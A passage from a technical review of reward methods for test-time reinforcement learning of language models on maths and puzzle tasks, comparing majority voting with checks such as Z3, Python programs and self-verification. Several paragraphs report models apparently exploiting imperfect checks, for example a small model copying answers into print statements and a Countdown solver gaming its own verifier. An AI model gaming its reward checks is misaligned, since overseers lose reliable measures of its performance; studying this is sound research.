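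The second model was a poor judge. Its verdicts were right 73.2% of the time, but only 39.4% of the answers it confirmed were correct. These figures imply that about a fifth of answers were correct, so rejecting every answer would have been more accurate. Still, the model confirmed 51.5% of the correct answers and, by the same calculation, only about 21% of the wrong ones. That difference is enough to improve a vote but not to replace it, and giving confirmed rollouts extra weight worked better than letting only those rollouts vote.

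A reliable check can help much more. Liao and colleagues also tried puzzles about two people who each either always lie or always tell the truth. A second model translated each solution into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 tested whether the constraints could all be true at once. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5% with this check, while plain voting lowered it to 48.6%.

### Remedies that use only the model's own answers

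Some methods try to make voting safer without a separate check. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500 to examine how right answers lose the vote. On problems where the model got worse or was always wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at first but almost none by the last third of training.

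As a warning sign, Lin and colleagues use the flip rate, the share of recent steps in which a problem's majority answer changed. It is high while answers compete and drops once one of them dominates, before accuracy visibly falls. Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses it in three ways:

- While the majority answer keeps changing, the problem's update gets less weight. (Scaling only the rewards would have no effect, because GRPO's normalisation cancels a constant factor.)
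- During this time, any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes also earns a small reward.
- If an answer later settles in with a large share, training skips that problem in some of the steps.

TTRL-Guard raised the average score on four maths benchmarks by 2.1 to 5.1 points over plain voting, depending on the model. For Llama, accuracy fell on 28.0% of problems instead of 60.2%.

TTRL-Guard addresses the early loss of right answers that still have many votes. In the group of 16, B has enough votes for the small reward, but receives it only if the majority answer has recently been changing. If A has led from the start, TTRL-Guard does little more than reduce the update's weight slightly. It also can't distinguish a wrong answer that overtook the right one from a right answer that overtook a wrong one, so it may skip problems on which training was going well.

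Weak majorities are another problem, because the advantage is largest when few rollouts earn the reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCRL, a method that rewards the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next one by more than 12.5 percentage points. SCRL also penalises an answer that has less than 12.5% of the votes and came from rollouts in which the model was less certain than average. The certainty condition is meant to protect right answers that are still rare.

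With 32 votes per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks when trained with SCRL, compared with 41.6% when trained with plain voting. Most of this gain came from Minerva, where the model trained with plain voting deteriorated badly. Without Minerva, the gain is 2.8 points, and with 64 votes it is 1.9. This pattern makes sense if SCRL mainly protects against unlucky samples, which are less common with more votes. SCRL doesn't protect against a popular mistake. In the group of 16, A has 62.5% of the votes and leads B by 31 points, so SCRL rewards A.

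Co-Reward, a method from 2025, asks each question in two wordings. In Chen et al.'s description, a sampled answer to one wording earns a reward if it matches the majority answer to the other. He et al. give a slightly different formula, which adds a point for matching each majority. Either version can expose a mistake that depends on the wording, but not one that comes from missing knowledge. A model that answers 0 to everything would also earn the reward under both wordings. Chen et al. note that rephrasing usually delays such exploitation without preventing it. In their experiments, Co-Reward beat plain voting by 2.1 points on one model and did slightly worse on the other two.

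Other signals distinguish only between rollouts that agree with the majority. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) gave such rollouts a small bonus based on the model's confidence or on how its uncertainty varied over the text. Both bonuses raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score by about two points over plain voting. But they don't change which answer wins the vote, even if that answer is wrong. Like pure confidence rewards, they can also keep training the model on a wrong answer that every rollout shares.

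### A model that checks its own puzzles

He et al. tested whether a model can check its own answers when checking is much easier than solving. In a Countdown puzzle, the solver combines given numbers into an expression that reaches a target, such as 25 + 3 × 7 to reach 46 from 3, 7 and 25. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles. Each model wrote a solution and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct.

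The paper is unclear about which score served as the reward. One sentence mentions an exact scoring program "for reward score computation", but a later one describes the model's own verdict as the "proxy reward used during training". The verdict must have been the reward in the self-verification runs. Otherwise, those runs would have been the same as the comparison runs with true rewards, and wrongly passing its own check would not have increased the model's reward. The exact scoring program supplied the reward in the comparison runs and measured how often the model's verdicts were right.

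Around step 200, the share of correct verdicts fell, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit its own check. The share then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. Self-verification also produced clearly higher accuracy than rewarding confidence. He and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to solve the puzzles and that the method resists exploitation.

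The rising success rate supports the claim about learning, but the recovery in the check's accuracy is weaker evidence that the check stayed reliable. A check that approved every solution would also become more accurate as more solutions were right, and random guessing would get a yes-or-no verdict right 50% of the time.

The wording of the checking prompt mattered too. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of the two prompts. Its instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

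### What makes a check useful

Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. A useful check therefore makes different mistakes from the solver. JURY-RL meets this condition well because a misreading by the solver does not directly affect the translation or the proof. The Python check depends more on the model that writes the programs. When Liao and colleagues used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, it often copied the rollout's answer into a print statement, so the check confirmed whatever the solver had written. The average fell to 14.3%, below the 15.7% from plain voting.

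The Countdown experiment suggests that the solver can also serve as the checking model. When Liao and colleagues had the solver write the checking programs, two of three models kept most of their gain on AIME 2024. Recomputing an answer in code seems different enough from reasoning in words to catch some mistakes. Co-Reward's check is slightly independent because it uses a second wording of the question. TTRL-Guard and SCRL have no independent check, because they only reinterpret the solver's own answers.

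A check also has to keep working as the solver improves. An exact program does, but a solver can learn which mistakes an imperfect check accepts. During a JURY-RL run with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of problems with a confirmed majority answer rose from 53.0% to 70.7%, and the share with a correct majority answer rose from 50.9% to 67.9%. Chen and colleagues report that about 85% of confirmed answers were correct throughout training. If so, the share of wrong majority answers that the system confirmed rose from about one in six to about one in three. This estimate is rough, but it is consistent with GRPO amplifying whatever a check accepts.

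The Countdown check kept working over one training run, though with a dip. Liao and colleagues' runs were short and used small sets of questions, so they provide little evidence about longer training. TTRL-Guard, SCRL and Co-Reward become less informative as the model's answers converge, which is when a warning would be most useful.

Finally, a check has to cover enough tasks, and limited coverage is JURY-RL's main weakness. The translating model produced a valid formal statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems, so coverage is lowest on hard problems, where votes are least reliable. Early in training, the proof attempts also took about 200 seconds per step, twice as long as the training itself, though the system saves its results and needs fewer new proofs later. Python programs suit problems that can be reduced to a calculation, and the Countdown check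 was tested on only one kind of puzzle. For programming tasks, ExeCRE can compare programs on random inputs, and ZeroCoder uses ten labelled problems to adjust its selection rule.

TTRL-Guard, SCRL and Co-Reward have the widest coverage but offer the least protection against a shared mistake.

Even a perfect check can't reward a right answer that the model never gives. In the JURY-RL run, 78% to 85% of the groups with a wrong majority contained no right answer. Checking the two or three most common answers instead of one therefore brought almost no improvement.
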